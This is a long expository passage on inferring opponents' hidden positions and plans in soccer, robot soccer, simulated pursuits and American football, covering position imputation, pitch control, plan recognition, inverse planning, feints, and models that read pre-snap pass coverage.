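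The error in a player's estimated position grew with the time since the player was last visible. It was between 3.3 and 8.9 metres for gaps of up to 9.6 seconds, and between 15.6 and 16.9 metres for longer gaps. Between 50% and 57% of the missing positions fell in these longer gaps, which the Graph Imputer's clips were too short to include.

### Robot players with a limited view

RoboCup's simulated players have to estimate where unseen players are during the match, using only what they have observed so far. A ten-minute match has 6,000 cycles, so each player acts every tenth of a second. The game server rounds directions to the nearest degree, and it rounds distances more coarsely the farther away an object is. Looking around the whole field takes at least six cycles. A widely used base program keeps an unseen opponent's position where the player last saw him and deletes it after 30 cycles.

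Sayareh, Sardari and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Opponents Position in Partial Observation Environment*, tried to improve on the assumption that an unseen opponent is still where it was last seen. They ran 1,000 games between two publicly available programs, recording what one player perceived and where every player actually was. A recurrent network given the last five cycles predicted an opponent's position better than an ordinary network, and both were more accurate than the last-seen position. The advantage grew the longer the opponent had been out of sight. They recommend using the prediction after three unseen cycles if the opponent is more than 1.5 metres away. They compared the models on a single opposing player and used the same opposing program throughout, so the networks may have learned that program's habits.

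Zare, Sayareh and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Denoising in CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team For RoboCup 2024*, used geometry to reduce the noise. A rounded distance and direction place a player somewhere in a small sector of the field. The program estimates his position as the middle of the overlap between that sector and the area he could have reached since the previous cycle. While he is out of sight, the area he could have reached keeps growing until a new sighting reduces it. The method improved estimates of opponents' positions by an average of 5.37 centimetres. That is very little on a 105-metre pitch, and Zare and colleagues gave no match results to show whether it helped the team.

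### An opponent who avoids detection

Players leave a broadcast picture because the camera follows the ball. An attacker who slips behind a defender's back is harder to track, because he chooses his position partly to stay out of sight. In *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability*, Ye, Natarajan and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme version of this problem in two simulated pursuits. In one, cameras, search parties and helicopters look for an escaped prisoner on a map of 2,428 by 2,428 cells. In the other, aircraft and ships look for a drug smuggler at sea. The prisoner heads for a hideout by a route that favours dense forest. If he notices a pursuer, he makes for the nearest dark forest, and if he still can't escape, he heads instead for a hideout the pursuers already know about.

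Ye and colleagues' model, GrAMMI, takes in the record of sightings and, in one version, the pursuers' own positions, which it combines with a graph network. Its output is a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions over the map:

$$p(y)=\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\Sigma_k$. If the prisoner might be heading for either of two hideouts, a separate component can represent each route.

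This works only if the components represent different possibilities. The training therefore also rewards *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(k;\,y,e)=H(k)-H(k\mid y,e)$$

Here $e$ is the network's summary of its input, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The value is high when another network can use the predicted location to identify the component that produced it.

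GrAMMI's *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigns to the true position, was 31.68% higher on average than that of earlier methods. The gain was 40.54% in the prison simulation and 18.39% in the smuggling one. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the units used to measure the map, but the difference between two log-likelihoods does not. On the dataset in which pursuers detected the prisoner least often, the version of GrAMMI without pursuers' positions scored 6.38 for his current position, compared with 5.12 for the best earlier method, so it typically assigned about 3.5 times the probability density to his true position. For his position an hour later, the ratio was about 2.3. The average distance error an hour ahead improved less, from 0.119 to 0.110.

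The mutual information term did not always help. On the smuggling dataset with the fewest detections, adding it to the version without pursuers' positions lowered the log-likelihood at all three time horizons. Including the pursuers' positions also had mixed results, although they can show where the opponent is not. Ye and colleagues suggest that each pursuer searches too little of the large map for finding nothing to be very informative. On a soccer pitch, a glance over the shoulder covers a much larger share of the places an attacker could be. Real attackers can also learn what a defender expects, whereas the prisoner followed the same written rules in training and testing.

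### How a misplaced player affects later analysis

An error of several metres may ruin an analysis or make no difference, depending on where it occurs. *Pitch control*, a common measure in soccer, shows why. It estimates the chance that each team would win the ball if someone played it to a given point. In Choi's version, this depends on how soon the nearest player from each team could get there:

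$$P(\text{defence})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t_a-t_d)/0.45}}$$

Here $t_a$ and $t_d$ are the shortest arrival times, in seconds, for the attack and the defence. If an attacker needs 2.0 seconds and an unseen defender needs 1.5, the defence has a 75% chance. Players in the model run at 7.8 metres per second, so placing that defender 7.8 metres too far away raises his time to 2.5 seconds and reduces the chance to 25%. The same mistake would barely change the defence's chance if the nearest attacker were five seconds farther away.

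Omidshafiei and colleagues calculated pitch control from players' true and estimated positions and compared the results across the whole pitch. They measured pitch control as the home team's chance minus the away team's, which runs from −1 to 1. The Graph Imputer's average error was 0.0207, or about one percentage point in one team's chance, while the earlier graph network, which used only past frames, had an error of 0.0418. These averages include the many places where the estimated players make no difference. In one example, the earlier network made a noticeably larger error around an unseen goalkeeper, where a mistake could badly mislead a coach.

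Choi measured the error outside the camera's view separately. Leaving out the unseen players gave an average error of 25 to 27 percentage points there, and using their offsets to estimate their positions reduced it to 12 to 14. The error in each team's share of the whole pitch fell from 11–13 points to less than 5.

The method that estimates players' positions most accurately does not always estimate pitch control most accurately. Among Everett and colleagues' simple methods, placing a player on a straight line between the locations of his events gave the smallest position error but the largest pitch-control error. Using his average position on the ball gave a slightly larger position error but a smaller pitch-control error.

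Estimating the positions of unseen players can also change a conclusion about a real match. Choi scored a Morocco possession against the Netherlands at the 2026 World Cup by how much space it created. The score was −10.9 with only the visible players and +4.7 with estimates for the others, which moved the possession from "dead" to "weak progression" on Choi's scale. Without full tracking data, Choi could not say which score was more accurate.

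Errors that always go in the same direction are the most serious for someone studying tactics. In a later paper, *How Much Velocity Does Off-Ball Space Value Need?*, Choi (2026) compared the effects of missing velocities and misplaced players. Ignoring velocity gives a sprinting player too little control of the space ahead of him and too much of the space behind. These errors nearly cancel over a match, but errors in position did not. A simpler formation method relied on visible teammates near the ball, so it placed unseen defenders too far forward and underestimated the defending team's control in front of its own goal by 5 to 9 percentage points in all three matches. An analyst using those estimates would overestimate the space attackers had behind the defence.

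## Matching movement to a known set of plays

If a team works from a limited set of plays, an observer who knows or has estimated the players' positions can compare their movement with each play and estimate which one is under way. Computer scientists call this *plan recognition* and the set of candidate plays a *plan library*.

The observer can apply Bayes' rule to a whole library of plays, just as the quarterback did to man and zone coverage, updating the probability of each play as the players move. Someone has to write down the plays, how often each occurs and how players move in it, or train a program to learn these from labelled examples. The program also needs each player's role and the play's start time as inputs. It assigns probabilities only to plays in the library, so they add up to 1 even when the team is running something else.

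### Intille and Bobick's football system

*Visual Recognition of Multi-Agent Action* (Intille, 1999) describes an early system for American football that Intille built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with his supervisor, Aaron Bobick. The system took every player's path as input. People had traced these paths by hand, but *Recognizing planned, multi-person action* (Intille and Bobick, 2001) still describes them as noisy.

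The system stores a play as a list of goals for each player, typically about five, such as dropping back five yards, blocking for the quarterback or catching the pass. It doesn't store paths, because receivers change their routes to get around defenders. Simple timing relations specify that one goal comes *before* another or that two happen *around* the same time. In a simplified play with four players, the quarterback drops back before he throws, two receivers turn at around the same time, and exactly one of them catches the ball.

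To detect each goal, the system uses a *belief network*, a set of uncertain facts linked by probabilities that describe how each depends on others. The network for catching a pass includes facts such as whether the play is still in progress and whether the paths of the ball and the player will meet within 30 video frames. It outputs a curve showing how the probability of the goal rises and falls during the play. No one can identify the exact frame in which a turn begins, so the program compares the curves for two goals and assigns a degree of certainty to each timing relation between them.

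A larger network then combines these relations into a single score for the play. It treats most of them as independent evidence, and Intille compares the result to a weighted vote. The independence assumption is false, since one defender can delay two receivers at once, but Intille points out that classifiers built this way often work well anyway.

Most of the work went into the goal detectors. Intille built more than 60 networks for individual goals, and one with thirty nodes could take three to five hours to build and longer to test. He also estimated the probabilities himself. Once the detectors existed, he could quickly add a new play to the library.

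Intille tested the system on 29 examples of 14 different plays, using a library of ten plays. The library contained the correct play for 25 of the examples, and the system ranked it first in 21 of those and second in the other four. Intille had used the same examples to develop the system, so this result probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. The task was also easier than choosing among ten plays, because the program first discarded any that didn't fit the players' listed positions. Based on the scores in the thesis, this left about five candidates on average, and guessing among them would have been right about six times in 25.

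### Recognising plays in robot soccer

Robot soccer teams often choose from a written playbook. In RoboCup's small-size league, overhead cameras show both teams where every robot is. *Predicting opponent team activity in a RoboCup environment* (Báez Santamaría, 2015) reports that Carnegie Mellon University's team divided matches into episodes and grouped similar ones to find its opponents' set plays. This strengthened its defence at the 2011 tournament, where most opponents used much the same plays as in earlier tournaments.

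In *Analysis of Multi-Robot Play Effectiveness and of Distributed Incidental Play Recognition*, McMillen and Veloso studied a harder case, in which four-legged robots could see only through their own cameras. Each camera covered less than 60 degrees and mostly followed the ball. The three opposing robots used either a balanced play, with an attacker, a defender and a supporter, or a play with three defenders. Against the same opponent, a team conceded 3.50 goals per game with the balanced play and 1.83 with three defenders, but never scored with the defensive play.

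Once a second, each robot reported its own position, the ball's position and the last opponent it had seen. McMillen and Veloso trained a *hidden Markov model* for each play. This kind of model represents a play as a sequence of unseen stages. It gives the probability of each observation at a given stage and the probability of moving to each possible next stage. At every time step, the program chose the play whose model gave a higher probability to all the observations so far.

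The researchers ran 24 ten-minute games, 12 against each play, and tested the program on games it had not trained on. It identified the play correctly at 88.63% of time steps, compared with 50% for guessing. The ball's position alone gave 86.98%, while the opponents' positions along the length of the field gave 69.54%. The ball was better evidence of the opponents' play because the robots saw it more often and more accurately than they saw the opponents.

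The program made most of its errors in the first 100 to 200 seconds of a game, against an opponent that kept the same play throughout. Taking that long to recognize a play would matter in a real match, because McMillen and Veloso intended the defensive play for protecting a lead near the end. If an opponent switched plays with two minutes left, the program might not detect the change in time, especially as it would still be counting evidence from the earlier play.

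### Premier League teams without a playbook

Open play in soccer has no clear breaks between one play and the next, which makes it hard to compile a library of plays. Lucey, Bialkowski and colleagues worked without one in *Characterizing Multi-Agent Team Behavior from Partial Team Tracings*, using records of on-ball events from all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2010–11 season. They estimated the ball's position at every second by assuming that it moved in a straight line at constant speed between events, then cut each spell of possession into overlapping five-second segments.

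For each zone of the pitch, they collected the segments that started there and measured how widely the ball travelled, using its *entropy*:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time the ball spent in zone $i$. Entropy is 0 if the ball stays in one zone, and 3 bits if it spends equal time in each of eight. The top five teams in the league had the highest average entropy, but among the other 15, entropy had no clear link with league position.

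Lucey and colleagues then tested whether a program could identify the home team in a match from its entropy map. It was right 30% of the time, compared with 19% when it used 23 ordinary match statistics and 5% for guessing. Using both the map and the statistics, it reached 47%. It often confused Stoke, Bolton and Blackburn with one another, as all three played a direct style with long passes. It also mistook Manchester United for West Ham in a match that United won 2–0 against Arsenal by defending compactly and counter-attacking.

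The maps can therefore show that a team has changed its style, but they don't predict its next move. High entropy also doesn't mean a team is hard for defenders to predict, because defenders can see which attackers are unmarked, while the maps record only the ball.

### Inverse planning

*Inverse planning* infers a player's goal from his movement by assuming that he moves efficiently towards it. The observer needs a list of possible goals and a way to calculate the most efficient path to each, but no library of movements. Albrecht and Stone note that an opponent may use a plan that a library cannot produce, and inverse planning avoids this problem. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested the idea as a model of human judgement. They showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes, and found that people's guesses about the figures'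 goals fitted an approximately rational inference of this kind.

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare two costs for each goal: that of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and that of the cheapest plan that does not. For movement through space, the second cost can be awkward to calculate. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved that the cost of the cheapest path overall gives the same answer in all but one special case. With start $s$, observed path $o$ and possible target $g$, a simple version is

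$$\Delta_g=C(s\to o\to g)-C(s\to g),\qquad P(g\mid o)\propto P(g)\,e^{-\beta\Delta_g}$$

where $C$ is the cost of the cheapest path, so $\Delta_g$ is the extra cost of going by way of the places where the observer saw the player. The number $\beta$ states how strongly the observer expects efficient movement.

Suppose an attacker starts at (0, 0), with coordinates in metres, and may be running to target A at (−15, 20) or target B at (15, 20). After five metres he is at (3, 4), on the direct line to B.

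| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance already run | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Distance left | 24.1 m | 20.0 m |
| Shortest route from the start | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Extra distance, $\Delta$ | 4.1 m | 0 m |

If both targets were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 0.5 per metre, the probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-0.5\times4.08})$, or about 89%. If film of earlier matches shows that he runs to A two times in three, the figure falls to 79%. The probability also depends heavily on $\beta$. With equal starting odds, it is 60% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 98% when $\beta$ is 1, so the observer needs other runs by similar players to choose a sensible value for $\beta$.

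The method tolerates some wandering. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, a walker on an 11-by-11 grid took a path that was not the shortest route to any of six possible targets. An earlier version of their method would have ruled out all six. The probabilistic version at first favoured three wrong targets, but by the eleventh step it had identified the right one.

Distance is only a rough measure of a player's effort. Masters and Sardina leave out speed and heading, although a sprinting player can't turn as easily as a walking one. A winger who curves his run to stay onside will also seem inefficient unless the calculation includes the offside rule. Decoy runs are even harder to interpret, because their purpose is to draw a defender away and the player may not care where he ends up.

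Calculating the costs can also be slow. According to *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), one version of the method took up to 30 times as long as a newer alternative because it planned a new path to every goal at each time step. Masters and Sardina found a shortcut for movement. The distance already run is the same for every target, so the observer can leave it out and rank the targets by $C(n\to g)-C(s\to g)$, where $n$ is the player's current position. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) uses the same formula and recommends calculating the costs in advance.

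### New plays and abandoned plays

Intille's test included four plays that were not in the library. Their best matches scored between 0.57 and 0.72, while correctly recognised plays scored as low as 0.63. A cut-off just above 0.72 would have rejected all four unknown plays, but also three of the 21 correct answers. Four plays are too few to set a reliable cut-off, and Intille concluded that the system could not yet detect unfamiliar plays. He expected more detailed descriptions to help, since the wrong play can match a vague description more easily.

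Inverse planning works better than a library of plays when a new play uses new routes to familiar targets. It has the same weakness as a library when the target is missing from its list.

A play can also change after it starts, for instance when a quarterback finds his receivers covered and runs with the ball. Intille's system allows for small changes in a player's path, but not for goals in a different order from the library's. Baker and colleagues allow the goal to change during the movement. In the example above, suppose the observer allows a 10% chance that the attacker will switch targets before the next observation. His belief in B then falls from 89% to $0.9\times0.885+0.1\times0.115$, or about 81%. He will respond sooner if the attacker turns towards A, but will take longer to become sure of B if the attacker keeps going that way.

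Báez Santamaría proposed predicting only the opponent's next formation, because teams that adapt during a match may not finish their planned plays. The idea is reasonable, but the test did not support it. The program trained on three invented plays mixed with random formations, and on average it predicted the wrong combination of position, velocity and team centre for 5.6 of the six robots.

### Plays that begin alike

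Two plays are indistinguishable while both predict the same movement. If the attacker in the example runs 12 metres straight up the middle, he has 17 metres left to either target. The extra distance is 4 metres for both, so the probabilities stay at 50:50. In Ghimire and colleagues' solution for a player racing to a hidden target, the player likewise heads for the average position of the targets before turning.

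Masters and Sardina describe a measure of this problem called *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take on an efficient path before an observer can identify its goal. Researchers use it to redesign spaces so that goals become clear sooner. An attacking coach would want the plan to become clear later and could choose plays with long shared openings, but teammates still have to recognise the play. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a similar cost-based model of an observer to make plans easier to read.

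Masters and Sardina also calculate how close an agent must be to a target before that target is certain to be the most probable. For two equally likely targets on an open pitch, the distance from B is

$$r_B=\tfrac12\left[d(A,B)+d(s,B)-d(s,A)\right]$$

where $d$ is straight-line distance. In the example, this gives $\frac12(30+25-25)=15$ metres. A defender who waits until the attacker is that close will have B as his best guess, but he may be too late to cover it.

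Some plays differ only in what a player is thinking. Intille describes two plays that are identical except for which receiver the quarterback looks to first. If the quarterback throws to his second choice because the first is covered, an observer must work out why he changed his mind before identifying the play. For plays that differ slightly in movement, a model trained on many labelled examples may find cues that a hand-written description omits.

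### Opponents who know they are watched

An attacker who knows that defenders expect efficient movement can mislead them by running five metres towards B and then turning to A. The detour lengthens his run from 25 metres to 29.1, and just before he turns, the observer gives B a probability of 89%.

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula can become more confident as movement becomes less efficient. In one test, an agent walked towards one of three targets and then kept looping back to the same spot. With $\beta$ set at 0.1, the probability of that target was 42% on the agent's first visit to the spot and 48% on its tenth, although the loops favoured none of the targets. Masters and Sardina's remedy is to reduce $\beta$ when a path is wasteful for every target. They set it to

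$$\beta=\left[\max_g\frac{C(s\to g)}{C(s\to o\to g)}\right]^{\gamma}$$

The ratio is 1 when the agent has taken an efficient path to at least one target, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly confidence drops when it has not. With $\gamma=2$, the probability of the leading target fell from 98% on the first visit to 34% on the tenth, which is close to an even split among the three targets.

This correction does not account for feints, as the pitch example shows. If the attacker wanders for an extra 25 metres before reaching (3, 4), the best ratio is 25/50. Squaring it and multiplying by the original $\beta$ of 0.5 gives 0.125, and the probability of B falls from 89% to 62%. But if he runs straight to (3, 4) as a feint, his path is still perfectly efficient for B, so the ratio is 1 and the observer keeps the probability of B at 89% until the attacker turns.

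To allow for a single convincing feint, the observer has to estimate how often the attacker uses one. Suppose the attacker always starts towards B when he is going there, and also does so on 30% of his runs to A. If the two targets are equally likely, there is only a 77% chance that an attacker who starts towards B is going there. The attacker can change how often he feints, so the observer has to keep updating the estimate.

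## Reading a pass defence before the snap

An observer who suspects deception can sometimes make the other side move before he commits himself, as the offence does in American football before play starts. The quarterback wants to know whether he faces man or zone coverage, because a combination of routes that beats one may fail against the other. To find out, the offence sends a receiver jogging sideways behind the line, which coaches call *motion*. A defender following him suggests man coverage, while defenders passing him on to one another and shifting in the direction he is moving suggest zone.

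The quarterback has little time to watch how defenders react to a receiver's motion. Nguyen and Yurko (2025), in *A multilevel model with heterogeneous variances for snap timing*, studied 2,198 passing plays in which a receiver was still moving at the snap and then ran a route. The median time from the start of his motion to the snap was 1.7 seconds. The quarterback would see more by waiting longer, but a predictable wait would help the defenders time their rush. Nguyen and Yurko found that quarterbacks who varied the timing more faced less disruption from the defence, although better quarterbacks may be better at both varying the timing and avoiding disruption.

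Coaches have traditionally judged these reactions by eye, from film. Statisticians outside the clubs could do little until the NFL's 2025 Big Data Bowl, an annual public competition, released tracking data that for the first time covered the whole period before the snap. According to the NFL (2025), more than 400 data scientists took part, and the finalists included entries on predicting disguised defences and on the uncertainty created by safeties, the defenders who usually line up deepest. The winners, Smit Bajaj and Vishakh Sandwar, looked for small signs that reveal a coverage. SumerSports' *Big Data Bowl 2026* describes how they built their entry, *Exposing Coverage Tells in the Presnap*, on an open-source attention model.

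### Working out whom each defender is guarding

Tracking data shows where a defender is but not whom he is supposed to guard. Dutta, Yurko and Ventura (2019), in *Unsupervised Methods for Identifying Pass Coverage Among Defensive Backs*, used a program that groups defenders by how they move, without any labelled examples. Every tenth of a second, it gives each defender a probability of playing man coverage and of playing zone. On one play, two defenders lined up close to their receivers, as they would in man coverage, and the program gave man coverage a high probability until their movement showed that they were playing zone. On another, it gave a defender a 54% probability of zone and 46% of man coverage. He was close to a receiver and moved much as the receiver did, but a nearby teammate might have been guarding the same receiver.

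Michels, Bajons and Fischer (2026), in *Integrating Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for the Prediction of Defensive Schemes*, used the motion before the snap. They kept 3,963 plays with motion from the Big Data Bowl data, which Nguyen and Yurko date to the first nine weeks of the 2022 season. For each play they selected the five offensive players who could run out to catch a pass and the five defenders closest to them. This left out the linemen, the linebackers lined up to rush the quarterback, and usually the deep safeties.

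Their program is a hidden Markov model, the kind that McMillen and Veloso used to recognise plays in robot soccer. Here the hidden state is the receiver a defender is guarding, and the observation is the defender's sideways position on the field. If $S_t$ is the receiver he is guarding at time $t$ and $Y_t$ is his own position, then

$$Y_t \mid S_t=j \;\sim\; \mathcal N\big(y_j(t-0.4),\ \sigma^2\big)$$

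The defender's position follows a bell curve centred on where receiver $j$ was 0.4 seconds earlier, and $\sigma$ measures how closely defenders stay level with the men they guard. The delay allows for reaction time, and Michels and colleagues found that 0.4 seconds fitted best among delays from 0.1 to 0.5. At the median timing that Nguyen and Yurko found, a quarterback would therefore see the defender react for about 1.3 seconds.

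The model also needs the chance that a defender switches from receiver $i$ to receiver $j$ in the next tenth of a second. Compared with the chance that he stays with $i$, it is

$$\frac{P(i\to j)}{P(i\to i)}=\exp\left(\beta_0+\beta_1 d_{ij}+u+v+w\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the sideways distance between the two receivers. Switches are likelier between receivers who are close together. The terms $u$, $v$ and $w$ allow for the defender's position, his team and the particular play. Cornerbacks, who usually guard the widest receivers, had a $u$ of −0.178, and free safeties had 0.175. In otherwise identical circumstances, a cornerback's odds of switching were therefore about 30% lower. Linebackers and strong safeties were close to the average.

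A play from a game between the Kansas City Chiefs and the Arizona Cardinals shows why the model needs these switching probabilities. Marco Wilson, an Arizona cornerback, was guarding Mecole Hardman, who went in motion and crossed paths with the running back Jerick McKinnon. For a moment Wilson was as close to McKinnon as to Hardman. The model gave him a 98.3% chance of staying with Hardman over the next tenth of a second, a 1.5% chance of switching to McKinnon, and a 0.2% chance of switching to Travis Kelce, who was farther away.

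While Hardman and McKinnon are level, Wilson's sideways position fits both equally well and is no evidence for either. Suppose the model was 99% sure of Hardman when they drew level, and ignore the other receivers. Each tenth of a second then takes the belief 3% of the way back towards even odds. After half a second, the probability that Wilson is still guarding Hardman is

$$0.5+0.49\times(1-2\times0.015)^5\approx0.92$$

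A program that simply chose the nearest receiver in each frame could have assigned Wilson to McKinnon and then back to Hardman.

Once the model has its parameters, it can *decode* a play by calculating the probability that a defender is guarding each receiver at each moment:

$$P(S_t=j\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)$$

The calculation uses the defender's positions from the start of the motion to the snap at time $T$, so later frames can correct the estimates for earlier ones. The quarterback has also seen the whole motion by the snap, so he could make the same corrections.

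The model has no state for guarding an area, so it has to match a zone defender with one of the five receivers, and signs of zone appear only when he switches from one receiver to another. Groom, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Off Ball Defensive Role and Performance Evaluation*, used a similar model for corner kicks in soccer, in which a defender's hidden duty can be to mark an opponent or guard a zone. Michels and colleagues also leave out how far a defender stands from the line of scrimmage, so their guarding model cannot distinguish a defender directly in front of a receiver from one who gives him ten yards. It also treats the defenders as independent, apart from the shared term for the play, although two defenders who swap receivers must do so together.

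### From guarding to man or zone

Decoding produces five probabilities for each of five defenders in every frame, which is too much for a classifier trained on fewer than 4,000 examples, so Michels and colleagues reduced each play to four numbers. They took each defender's most probable receiver in each frame and counted the total number of switches and the number of defenders who switched at least once. The other two numbers were the play's own tendency to switch, $w$, and an average entropy.

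To calculate the entropy, they found the share of the motion that each defender spent on each receiver. With natural logarithms, a defender who spent three quarters of the motion on one receiver and the rest on another has an entropy of 0.56. If his four teammates never switched receivers, the average for the play is 0.11, close to the median of 0.13. This measure does not include the model's uncertainty. If the model rates a defender at 51:49 between two receivers throughout the motion, his entropy is 0, the same as if his assignment were certain. Michels, Bajons and Koslik (2025), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe a version that includes this uncertainty by using the full probabilities.

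The researchers then trained classifiers on three sets of information. The first set was available before the motion and consisted of the score, the clock, the yards needed, the players' positions and the shape of each team. The second added six simple measures of how far the players moved before the snap, and the third also added the four numbers from the hidden Markov model. The correct answers came from Pro Football Focus (PFF), a company whose staff chart NFL games.

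Defences played zone on 2,980 of the 3,963 plays and man on 983, close to the 25% assumed for man in the invented example at the start. Always answering "zone" is right 75.2% of the time, so an accuracy of 78% would be only a small improvement. Two other scores are more useful. The AUC of a constant forecast is 0.5, because it cannot rank one play above another. *Log loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to the coverage actually played, and lower is better. A forecast that gives zone a probability of 90% scores 0.11 on that play if the defence plays zone and 2.30 if it plays man. Giving man a probability of 24.8% on every play gives a log loss of 0.560, and a classifier must score lower than that to be useful.

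The baseline also changes over time. PFF's *How the NFL is Evolving* (2025) reports that defences played man coverage on 22.6% of snaps in 2025, down from more than a third seven seasons earlier. A program that always answered "zone" would therefore have become more accurate over that period, and would have been right about 77% of the time in 2025.

Michels and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier: a form of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. They tested both on plays held out of training and repeated the whole procedure with 50 random splits. XGBoost did better on accuracy, AUC and log loss. Classifiers without motion data did worst on all three measures. Adding the simple measures of movement improved them substantially, and adding the guarding numbers improved them further.

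An improvement in a score might come from luck in one dataset, so they also tested whether the guarding numbers contained anything that the other information did not. The test trains one model to predict the coverage, $Y$, from the other information, $Z$, and another to predict the guarding number, $X$, from the same information. It then checks whether the errors of the two models are related:

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-\mathbb E[Y\mid Z])(X-\mathbb E[X\mid Z])\big]$$

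Switches carry extra information if plays with more switches than their other features suggest also turn out to be zone more often than those features suggest. If the guarding numbers added nothing, this relationship would be zero. For all four numbers together, the chance of a relationship at least as strong as the observed one appearing by accident was about 0.0002.

Each of the four numbers also passed the test when Michels and colleagues tested it alone, and higher values of each indicated zone coverage. When they tested each number after allowing for the other three, only the play's tendency to switch still added anything, with a p-value of about 0.005. All four numbers mostly measure how much the defenders exchange receivers.

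The researchers used the same classifiers to rank teams. For each team, they trained the classifiers on every other team's plays and compared forecasts made with and without motion. On 121 of the Chiefs' 158 motion plays (77%, the largest share in the league), including motion raised the forecast probability of the coverage the defence played. Michels and colleagues take this as a sign that the Chiefs use motion well, but that assumes their quarterback notices the same cues the classifiers use. A team also ranks higher if it happens to face defences that react openly to motion.

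### Predicting every defender's duty

A quarterback who knows that a defence is in zone must still work out who is guarding which part of the field. *Decoding Defensive Coverage Responsibilities in American Football* (Song, Diewald and colleagues, 2026) describes attention models, trained at Amazon and the NFL, that predict each defender's responsibility. One model predicts which receiver, if any, the defender is matched with. Another predicts which of 20 duties he has, such as covering the deep right of the field or, for a pass rusher, no coverage at all.

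Each model applies attention along each player's path and across all the players, as Hughes and colleagues' model did for unseen soccer players. Unlike the hidden Markov model, these models are trained on people's labels, again from PFF. Song and colleagues trained them on passing plays from 2020 to 2023 and tested them on plays from 2024. During training they cut plays off at the snap, at the throw or at a random point, so that the models learned to give an answer at any moment.

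The paper's headline figure is an accuracy of about 89%, but that includes movement after the snap. With only what happened before the snap, the models were less accurate, especially at naming the receiver:

| Tracking data from three seconds before the snap | Correct receiver | Correct duty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the snap | 75.1% | 88.3% |
| Up to the throw | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| Up to the ball's arrival | 89.4% | 91.8% |

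The 75.1% is probably the fairest figure for an offence reading the defence. The 88.3% for duties is higher, but the model that predicts duties also receives the whole team's coverage as an input. This input is the true label in training and a separate model's prediction in use. Song and colleagues do not say whether that separate model uses only data from before the snap. If it also uses later movement, the 88.3% relies on information that nobody had before the play.

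Watching for longer before the snap hardly helped. Given only the last second, the model identified the correct receiver 75.0% of the time, about as often as with three seconds. Motion can still be informative, because Song and colleagues tested passing plays in general, while Michels and colleagues tested only plays with motion, which may also end in the last second or two. A model given only the movement from the snap to the ball's arrival was right 89.3% of the time, so what happens before the snap hardly matters once the play is under way. Disguising its coverage therefore helps a defence only against opponents who have to decide early.

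The model's errors tend to come in groups. On about 70% of plays, it had correctly predicted every coverage defender's duty by the time the ball arrived. If it had an independent 92% chance of being right about each of seven defenders, it would get all seven right on only 56% of plays. The actual figure is higher because the defenders' duties fit together as parts of the team's coverage, so the model usually gets them all right when it identifies the coverage and gets several wrong when it doesn't. It made six or more errors on about 3% of plays. A quarterback who misjudges the coverage is also likely to be wrong about several defenders.

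Song and colleagues also built a model to decide, after a pass, which defender had been responsible for the targeted receiver. The NFL's previous method, which chose the nearest defender when the ball arrived, matched the human label 76.4% of the time. The new model, with some added rules, matched it 88.2% of the time. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to a defender's assignment, even when the analyst knows how the play ended.

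### When the labels are wrong

All these accuracies measure agreement with people who watched film. The labellers gave each defender one label per play, usually describing the end of it, although defenders often exchange receivers during a play. On one play that Song and colleagues show, a cornerback appeared to be covering a tight end, then let him go and moved into a zone. The model matched the labels for all five matchups halfway through the play but for only three by the end, apparently because the label described the middle of the play. The model may have been right about where the defenders finished.

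Other labels were probably mistakes. On one play, the labels assigned a safety a quarter of the deep field to guard but assigned nobody the quarter beside him, which PFF's rules do not allow. Some duties also fit none of the 20 categories. The same safety, for example, seemed to be waiting for any receiver who crossed the field from the other side.

Coverage is even harder to identify on quick throws. When a quarterback threw within two seconds of the snap, the labellers recorded four defenders sharing the deep field, perhaps because the cornerbacks had lined up well back. The model classified only the two safeties as deep, since they kept retreating while the cornerbacks stayed almost still. The ball was thrown before the coverage could develop, so it may be impossible to tell from the film which label is right.

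Song and colleagues conclude that their models are probably more accurate than the reported figures. The correct label was among the duty model's two most probable answers 97% of the time, which is consistent with many errors being close calls. But they looked for bad labels mainly among the model's errors. A wrong label that the model reproduced would count as a success, and a model trained on four seasons of labels can learn the labellers' habits along with the coverages. Having several experts label the same plays separately would be a better check, because it would show how often they agree.

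A receiver's reputation may also affect the labels. Human labellers recorded double coverage, in which at least two man defenders guard one receiver, on 1,179 of 21,567 passing plays in 2024. The models found nine cases involving the receiver Tre Tucker, and the labellers found none. Song and colleagues suggest that people notice double coverage more readily when the receiver is a star. But with only nine cases, a handful of mistakes by the models would explain the difference equally well.

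### Measuring disguise

Many disguises depend on the safeties. In *single-high* coverage, one safety defends the deep middle while the other plays closer to the line, and in *two-high* coverage both stay deep. A defence can line up with two deep safeties and move one forward at the snap. *The coverage that turned the Seahawks into Super Bowl winners* (Reber, 2026) reports that defences used two-high coverage on 32.9% of passing plays in 2018 and 42.0% in 2025. A quarterback who always expected a coverage other than two-high would have been right 67% of the time in 2018 but only 58% in 2025, so it has become more valuable for quarterbacks to read the safeties correctly and for defences to mislead them.

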